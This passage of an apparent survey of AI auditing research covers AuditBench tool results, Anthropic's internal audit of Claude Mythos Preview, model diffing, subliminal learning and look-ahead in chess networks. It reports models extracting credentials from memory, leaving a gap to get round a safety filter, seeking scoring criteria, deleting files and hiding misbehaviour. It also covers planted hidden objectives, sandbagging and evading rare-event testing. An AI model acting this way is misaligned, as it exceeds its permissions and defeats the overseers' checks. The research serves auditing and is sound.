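| Text completion with a helper | A helper model writes up to 100 openings, which the audited model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The audited model writes the user's next message in up to 100 situations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The audited model continues up to 100 responses whose first words the helper chose | 51.6% |
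| The same three without a helper | The agent has to invent each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | Another automated auditor supplies its 50 most suspicious conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes activations in a direction meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, the document-trained models with weaker concealment, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger concealment.

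This doesn't contradict the result of the earlier game, in which the winning teams had the weights and data. The AuditBench agent could not search the training data, which had been key for Bricken and colleagues' investigator. Plain-text completion also gives more access than an ordinary chat user has.

The averages hide large differences between the groups of models. Text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of the time on the two document-trained groups. The four groups are the same size, so its overall average implies a success rate of about 31 per cent across the two conversation-trained groups. On the hardest group, conversation-trained models with stronger concealment, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

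### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigating agent. In one test, a language model received a tool's output in a single prompt and guessed the behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether at least a tenth of the outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but gave the agent little help, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

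Part of the reason is that the agent underused the tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it had to write the inputs itself, it succeeded only about 15 per cent of the time on behaviours that the version with a helper reliably revealed.

Tools can also distract the auditing agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Agents with summaries detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering made models claim faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

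The third problem is turning evidence into a hypothesis. One planted behaviour was to write code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which were clues to the behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A judge who knows the answer can see why such a feature matters, but an auditor has to think of the answer first. The second test without an agent is therefore weak evidence of how useful a tool will be in a real audit.

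Internal tools did sometimes improve detection. In the easiest group, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, where it used features for AI governance to decide what to ask about. It detected the bias in 14 audits with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, and in 15 with either prefilling or text completion with a helper.

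### Internal analysis of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers also audit models whose faults they don't know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners in April, describes such an audit. Staff read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, and used automated tools to screen a significant share of the transcripts from reinforcement learning. This account is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis of the model's internals without the weights.

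Part of the screening used the model's activations.

1. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, and identified features for concepts chosen in advance, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested.
2. It regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 per cent, compared with a reference set.
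3. A Claude-based program grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups with an uninteresting explanation, such as a character in a story telling a lie.
4. Staff read the most worrying groups.

The search covered many inputs but only one layer, and mainly concepts that someone had thought to list. For each feature, the threshold would also flag about one in 100 transcripts like those in the reference set, whatever they contained, so the results depend heavily on the filtering. In one transcript that passed the filtering, the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active.

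Staff then examined the most serious incidents, which involved earlier versions of the model. In one, a user asked for a signed change to some code, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the computer for them, then tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active as it did so.

In another case, a safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous permission to a script. The model agreed with the block, then left a place in the script where the user could add the permission later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. But an activation verbaliser, a tool much like an activation oracle, described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the evasion of a check but do not show that the model represented the evasion as wrong.

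The card's introduction makes a broader claim, that internal analysis of such episodes showed earlier versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". Anthropic acknowledges that the verbaliser may also invent details, so neither tool settles whether those versions were aware of the deception.

Changing the activations provides better evidence about causes. Anthropic took real transcripts in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, cut them off just before the destructive action, and let the model continue. Adding vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, while adding vectors for negative emotions or careful, systematic thinking made them less likely. Features for transgression encouraged the action in some contexts and prevented it in others by making the model more cautious, so an active "transgression" feature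 doesn't reliably predict what the model will do.

The card's broadest conclusion is that the model has no significant coherent misaligned goals. Evidence for this comes from the internal analysis, the behavioural tests, the review of training data and the reports from early users. The internal analysis makes a more distinctive contribution by helping to explain particular incidents.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 similarly reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user's benefit, and that internal analysis indicates it is aware they are transgressive. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review, argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify. One concern is that the evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies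 to the Mythos Preview audit, since Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and the verbaliser was a modified earlier version of the model being audited.

### Are planted objectives easier to find?

Success rates come from models with planted faults, and natural faults may be harder to find. Planting a behaviour takes only short, narrow training, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's activations. A fault that develops gradually throughout training might leave no such trace.

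The tools may also detect how researchers planted a behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Text completion works best on models that learned from documents, which are plain text. When the model that praises Anthropic staff wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations included such users. This exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits where concealment was weaker. An accidental objective might have no training examples that describe or demonstrate it so directly.

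Planted faults can also mislead in the other direction. Researchers have run games about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a post by the researchers who ran one of these games, says some of their planted sandbaggers were probably too similar to honest models that just needed better prompting. It adds that real sandbaggers might not represent what they do as deliberate, in which case methods that look for an intention to deceive would miss them.

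One reply is to vary the training, as AuditBench does, and to trust a tool only if it works across all the variants. No tool in the benchmark meets that standard, given the results on the hardest group. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* suggests giving the test model a training history that resembles a plausible one for the real model. Its example is a model that learns to cheat for reward during reinforcement learning and then becomes misaligned more generally. If the training is similar, the internal representations should be roughly similar too. This reply seems better, though it only covers faults whose origins researchers can already imagine.

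AuditBench's developers also found, by accident, a fault in their models that nobody had planted. They had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanted behaviour. In 20.3 per cent of them, the audited model finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. Nearly all these transcripts came from models with the stronger concealment training. The developers traced the problem to a bug that had put user messages into the responses the models were trained to imitate, affecting about 11 per cent of the training pairs. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

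Here a broad search found a real fault, and the training data explained it. But the fault was frequent and easy to see, and the models had not been trained to hide it. The scan also flagged odd behaviours that the researchers could not reliably reproduce in about 17,000 further samples. These behaviours may have been chance errors or faults too rare to confirm.

### What a failed search shows

How much a failed search shows depends on how often the search would have succeeded if there had been something to find. Let p be the auditor's initial probability that the model has a certain fault, and s the chance that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of a fault after it finds nothing is

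p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. The best AuditBench tool finds a hidden objective 58 per cent of the time, so a failed search with it lowers that chance to 9.5 per cent. On the hardest group of models, where the average success rate over all tools was 22.2 per cent, a failed search lowers it only to about 16 per cent. These success rates are generous, because an agent in AuditBench succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is right, while a real auditor has no answer key for checking guesses. Nobody knows the success rate for hidden objectives that arise naturally.

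Repeating an audit with the same agent helps less than it seems to. If the agent misses a fault because it never thinks of the right question, a hundred more audits may miss it too.

Detecting rare misbehaviour by sampling can take millions of conversations. If a model misbehaves in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Anthropic found clear cover-ups by earlier versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million transcripts of coding sessions. Even at a rate of one in a million, 100,000 test conversations would contain no case about 90 per cent of the time, and an auditor would need about 3 million for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

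A model could in theory exploit this by misbehaving so rarely that tests are unlikely to catch it. To test whether Mythos Preview could do so, Anthropic told it, in 4,000 separate attempts, to take a harmless action 1 per cent of the time. Without help, it never took the action. When the prompt suggested a way to generate random choices, it took the action 18 times, or 0.45 per cent of the time. The result is mildly reassuring about deliberately rare misbehaviour, but a fault can also be rare because the situation that triggers it is rare.

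The calculation also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how well transcripts from automated coding audits could pass for real use. The average score was 4.6 per cent, and it rose to 32.8 per cent when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and code. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, so the lack of realism may not have distorted the result in this case. However, Astral Codex Ten reports that a probe for awareness of being tested gave a positive result for Mythos Preview 8 to 17 per cent of the time. The real figure could be higher, because a probe may miss forms of awareness that were absent from its training examples.

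Anthropic's 24-hour review of an early version of Mythos Preview missed some risky behaviour. The model passed, and Anthropic made it widely available to staff, who later saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions. The company says it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed those versions. Its automated tests had not reproduced the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents occurred. Anthropic has since extended the tests, but says such behaviour is still difficult to evaluate outside real use.

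## Comparing two models to find what training changed

An auditor who already trusts one model can save work on a second by examining only what differs between them, much as programmers review an update by reading only the changed lines. Researchers call this model diffing. They usually compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. For example, a developer trains a base model to predict ordinary text, then fine-tunes it on conversations to make a chat model.

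*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so it should change less, and the changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. Fine-tuning also introduces many of the behaviours that worry auditors, such as flattery. Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

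### One dictionary for two models

An analyst could train a separate sparse dictionary for each model, but dictionaries often disagree even when they describe the same model. The crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a single sparse dictionary trained on the activations of both models as they read the same text. Each feature has one strength f for the pair,

f = ReLU(e_base · h_base + e_chat · h_chat + b),

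where h_base and h_chat are the two models' activations at the same layer, and training sets the vectors e and the number b. Each feature also has two directions, d_base and d_chat. Apart from a constant, the sum of f × d_base over all features approximates h_base, and the sum of f × d_chat approximates h_chat. Training minimises

½‖error_base‖ + ½‖error_chat‖ + μ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖).

The errors are the parts of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reproduce, and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. The last term, an L1 penalty, keeps most features inactive, and μ sets its strength.

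If a feature helps to reproduce only the chat model, its base direction serves no purpose, and the penalty should shrink it to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore sorted features by the relative length of their two directions:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)].

Two directions of equal length give a score of 0.5, while a chat direction of length 1 and a base direction of length 0.05 give 0.975. Minder and colleagues classify a feature as chat-only if its score is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

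### Shared features that look new

A feature that exists only in the chat model should have a base direction of zero. But Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can also produce a base direction of zero for a feature that the base model does have.

In complete shrinkage, the base model has the feature but uses it more weakly than the fine-tuned model does. Removing the base direction then lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error, so the feature's contribution ends up in the base model's error term.

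In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. If both directions have length 1 and the feature's strength is 3, the penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 for one shared feature and 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6 for two separate features, so it does not favor the correct description.

To detect these errors, the researchers took each supposedly chat-only feature and looked for the multiple β of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations:

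minimise Σ ‖β f d_chat − h_base‖² over many texts.

They did the same for the chat model and divided the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Fitting the base model's error term instead of its full activations detects shrinkage, and fitting the crosscoder's reconstruction detects decoupling.

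Their correction replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. This rule doesn't push the length of a direction towards zero, and splitting a shared feature uses up two of the fixed number of activations instead of one. The table shows how many features each crosscoder marked as specific to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those failed the test.

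| Fine-tuned model | L1: marked | L1: false | BatchTopK: marked | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The corrected method marks no features in the last two rows, although the extra training presumably changed something. The medical and reasoning models may mostly use features that their predecessors already had.

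### What the chat features explain

Many of the chat-only features in Gemma are easy to interpret. One responds to questions about the model's own feelings. Its strength is 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others respond to harmful requests or to false statements by the user. About 40 per cent activate mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

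To measure how much these features matter, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They added the chat contributions of chosen features to the base model's middle-layer activations, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding every feature in the dictionary closed 59 per cent of the gap between the hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, and 78 per cent near the start of a response. But over whole responses, the chat model's error term closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. An auditor who reads only the features therefore misses much of the difference between the two models, even at the one layer the crosscoder covers.

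A feature correctly marked as chat-only may not be new either. The L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of a base-only and a chat-only feature that pointed in nearly the same direction. In 60 per cent of these pairs, the two features were active mostly in different contexts. Chat training may have given an old feature a new use, and the crosscoder can't distinguish this from the model learning a new feature.

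### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A much simpler comparison works well when the fine-tuning data all concern one subject. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference

δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original

at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the average difference still revealed its subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, δ translated into words such as "Culinary". When the researchers added a multiple of δ to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer turned into a cake recipe.

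They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 fine-tuned test models had learned. With five questions to each model, the agent identified the general subject for 91 per cent of them. An agent without the activation differences did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The success rate for specific details was 30 per cent with the activation differences and 1 per cent without them.

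The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking a little on every input. Removing the direction δ made the three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, but made two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

This helps anyone checking a narrowly fine-tuned model, but it also supports the worry that the planted faults in auditing games are easier to find than natural ones. Broad chat training left little or no such trace. When the researchers mixed the baking documents and similar sets with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents mostly failed. But mixing can also weaken the planted behaviour. One Llama model lost its trace when ordinary text made up only a tenth of the fine-tuning data, and it also learned the false facts less well.

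### Models with different architectures

New models often have no close predecessor to compare against. A crosscoder can in principle compare unrelated models, since it learns a separate direction for each, but before 2026 researchers had published crosscoder comparisons only between a model and its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model.

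An ordinary crosscoder favours shared features because each one reduces the error for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model and fixed those features' directions in the other model at zero. In an artificial test with known answers, their method recovered more of the features unique to one model, but it also produced more false positives.

Researchers found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed it. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In GPT-OSS, they unexpectedly found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

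Most features in the reserved parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screening. The results also varied across the five training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five, American exceptionalism in four, and narrower features about China in two or three. An exclusive feature doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may represent agreement with the Communist Party in a form that has no single matching direction.

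The case for diffing is also weaker when different companies trained the two models from scratch. Fine-tuning should change only part of a model, but these models could differ almost everywhere, so comparing them may not narrow the search much.

### Comparing only the outputs

Auditors can also compare what two models write, without access to the models' internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped the descriptions into general hypotheses. In the other, the researchers ran the answers through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often on one model's text. They then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

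The two methods were about equally accurate. Both detected harmful advice from a version of Qwen trained on risky financial advice, though it appeared in only 3.4 per cent of answers. Only the simpler method detected that the model's answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found an undocumented increase in tables. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

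The autoencoder examined the reader model's activations, not those of the models being compared, so these results don't show that access to those models' internals is unnecessary. In a harder case, researchers had trained a Gemma model to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method found this assumption, which never appeared in the collected answers. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

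### Faults that both models share

No comparison can reveal a fault that is the same in both models. If the activations are a + c in one model and b + c in the other, then

(a + c) − (b + c) = a − b,

and the common part c disappears. A crosscoder would keep c but label it as shared, so an analyst who reads only the exclusive features would never see it. A comparison of outputs fails in the same way if both models give the same bad answer.

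A clean diff therefore shows at most that the new model is no worse than the old one in the respects examined. Any conclusion that the new model is safe also depends on the audit of the old one, so errors in that audit carry over. Even a sound audit may not be enough, because fine-tuning can cause a shared feature that was harmless in the old model to become active in situations where it does harm.

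### Subliminal learning

Shared faults are especially hard to rule out because one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described this effect and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, mainly with Qwen2.5 7B.

1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
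2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on these lists.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before training, the model named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of answers. A student model trained only on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves did so in up to 50.4 per cent with Qwen's default system prompt (standing instructions). When the prompt called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9 per cent.

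Cloud and colleagues' theory explains this by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. In a simplified case, suppose the teacher differs from the common starting point by a small change Δ in its weights. On some unrelated input, its output then shifts by about g · Δ, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A student that starts from the same point and takes one small training step towards the teacher's output changes its weights by

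s = η (g · Δ) g,

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

s · Δ = η (g · Δ)²,

which is never negative. If Δ is (0.3, 0.1) and g is (1, 2), the output shifts by 0.5, the student moves by η(0.5, 1), and the overlap is 0.25η. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them.

A student with different starting weights has a different gradient. If its gradient were (−1, 2) and the teacher's output were again 0.5 higher than its own, the student would move by η(−0.5, 1), and the overlap would be −0.05η. This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that traits did not transfer between models with different starting weights.

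### Does transfer require a common origin?

Later work has disputed how robust subliminal learning is and whether it requires shared starting weights. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and learning a small correction to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of the correction. In the wolf experiment with the default prompt, the student named the wolf in 1 per cent of answers at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. The rank-32 student was trained and tested with the same system prompt, and its rate fell to 12.9 per cent when they tested it without one.

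In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, another small open model, instead of using LoRA, and found transfer. They also used versions of Pythia that differ in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median rise in probability in those runs.

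| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore does not require shared initial weights, though in Pythia they make it much stronger. The medians leave out the runs that did not beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect between different models, but one run in the last row produced a rise of 61.1 points. In a second family, OLMo, models with the same training text and different initial weights showed slightly more transfer than models with the same initial weights and different training text (3.4 points against 2.1). A weak effect appeared even between Pythia and OLMo.

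*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which appeared before these results, offers an explanation for weaker transfer between models. It argues that the student learns a direction in activation space that promotes the trait, and that part of this direction is specific to each model. Traits that researchers could not induce by adding such a direction, such as a love of raccoons, did not transfer. Tang and colleagues also found this relationship between steering and transfer, but it disappeared once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

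The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to general instructions. In the stronger of two set-ups, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8 per cent. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can also transfer, so testing the student only for the teacher's own trait may miss others it has picked up.

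### Why an audit should include a model's ancestry

Diffing can detect subliminal learning if the auditor has the right reference model. One of the 33 models in the study of narrow fine-tuning was a Qwen model that had picked up a preference for cats from number lists generated by a teacher model with the same preference. The agent identified the preference from the differences between the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, without asking the model anything. Comparing the student with its teacher would have missed the preference, because both have it.

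The auditor therefore needs to know which model the developer started from and which other models supplied training data, and needs access to a version from before the trait appeared. Intermediate versions can also matter. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that traits can surge during fine-tuning and then recede, so testing only the finished model can miss them.

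Records of training text are not enough, because a teacher can influence a student without writing any of it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that animal preferences transferred more consistently this way than through number lists, and with less training. They screened the text for the animal's name and related words. When they also removed 43 animal-name tokens from the training signal, this greatly reduced transfer between copies of the same model but did not eliminate it. An auditor who read all the text would still have to examine the teacher to find the source of the preference.

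Tracing a model's ancestry may not lead to an earlier version without the trait under investigation. If the base model picked up the trait during its original training, perhaps from web text that another model wrote, there is no earlier trained version to compare it with. The auditor then has to examine the base model on its own, without diffing to narrow the search.

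## Chess and planning systems with learned parts

A system's design can also narrow an audit. If the design assigns planning to one module and quick judgements to another, an auditor worried about planning can concentrate on the first. This is reasonable when people wrote both modules, but if training produced one of them, the design shows only what the developers wanted that module to do.

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, divides its work in this way. A hand-written program called Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations of the game. At each position it reaches, it calls a trained network, which estimates how promising each legal move is (the policy) and who is likely to win (the value). In the standard form of this search, the program next explores the move with the highest

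Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the network's policy estimate, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The engine finally plays the move with the most visits.

Training could favour look-ahead inside the network, even though the system is designed so that only the search program looks ahead. The network evaluates each position in a single pass, but developers train its policy to match the visit counts that a search produces. A network that computed some continuations itself would match those counts better.

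### Future moves inside the network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the policy network alone, which still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so an analyst can change the activations at one square and see how that affects the chosen move.

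The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded the puzzles that a weaker version of the network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. Of the rest, they kept the 22,500 that Leela solved. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so the rook makes the third move.

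For the patching experiment, they made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's answer but barely affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the altered board into Leela's run on the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the 61 less relevant squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

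Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights. Setting only the weight connecting those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together. A probe given the first move's target square predicted the third move's target square with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights, so its accuracy came mostly from what the trained network had learned.

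### From the experiments to the audit

These results suggest that an auditor could misplace part of Leela's planning. The argument has three steps:

1. The design assigns look-ahead to the search program and quick judgement to the network.
2. The network also computes some look-ahead.
3. An audit that accepts the design's boundary therefore looks for all the planning in the search program and misses the part inside the network.

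If an operator limits the search to a single position, the engine plays the policy's top move. In the example, it would still find the knight sacrifice, apparently using information about the rook's later move, even though anyone reading the code would conclude that it no longer plans.

One objection is that the evidence comes from selected positions. Puzzles are already unusual positions, and the filters kept only 2.5 per cent of them and favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original set. The results were weaker when the two squares differed.

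The second step requires only that look-ahead occurs in some positions, and selecting the puzzles doesn't undermine that claim. The researchers also chose the puzzles by the networks' answers, not their activations, so the filters don't explain why one attention weight mattered so much. The experiments don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games or how much of its strength depends on it. If look-ahead occurred only in rare sacrifices, the auditor's mistake would matter much less.

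In a follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that the mechanism varied between the groups. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's target square and the third move went elsewhere. When all three moves had different targets, no single head had a strong effect. Probes could also detect the seventh move, though not accurately, which is further ahead than the first study had shown.

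Cruz also tested 609 positions in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two good lines. Disrupting the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that the network weighs alternatives, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. But Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or has learned sophisticated patterns. The difference would matter for predicting how the network behaves in unfamiliar positions, where learned patterns might fail. Either way, the auditor has misplaced something, because the network's choice depends on squares that only later moves will reach.

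These experiments took little compute: about a day on a fast graphics processor for the first study, and two days on a consumer one for the second. They cover many positions but only a few of the network's mechanisms, and neither study fully describes how the look-ahead works.

### Solutions that the network finds and then discards

Finding look-ahead in the network is not enough to predict its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) estimated what Leela would play after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. On many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using filters similar to the first study's.

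The earlier experiments gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Look-ahead therefore also appears where Leela gets the answer wrong, which partly answers the objection about selection. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but Leela usually chose a quiet move. The researchers suspected that late layers bias the network towards safe play. To test this, they changed the activations after layer 13 in a direction that reduced the network's response to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

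This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but part of the improvement may have another cause. In a more general set of puzzles, the network with the same change also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before. In those cases, the late layers had no correct answer to override. Puzzles often reward aggression, so a more aggressive network may simply do better on them.

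Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the policy had learned these errors from the search it was trained to imitate. They ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the policy towards that move. The positions probably never came up in training, and the network applied a preference that works well in ordinary games.

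The network's preference also affects the search. Suppose c is 1, unexplored moves start with Q = 0, and every visit so far has gone to a rival move with P = 0.4 and Q = 0.5. By the formula above, the search first tries a winning move after 2 visits if its P is 0.5, but only after 83 if its P is 0.06. In the real engine, enough search recovers the forgotten solutions, but the final layer's policy requires more search than the previous layer's. On puzzles the network already solves, the final layer helps instead. An auditor therefore needs to test the network and the search together, using as much search as the deployed engine does.

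### Planning without a planning module

An auditor of Leela knows that one module plans, but some agents have no such module. Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a network for such tasks that repeats its internal computation several times before each action. The network has no built-in planning procedure, but it could learn one through reinforcement learning if planning helped. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the network solves more levels when it has extra computing steps before its first move.

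That behaviour suggests planning but could have other causes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the agent's activations. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions map the agent's intended routes. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time before it moved.

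To test whether the agent uses this map, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction towards the long route at its start. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random directions of similar size instead.

| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, random directions | Box goes the long way | Same, random directions |
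|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

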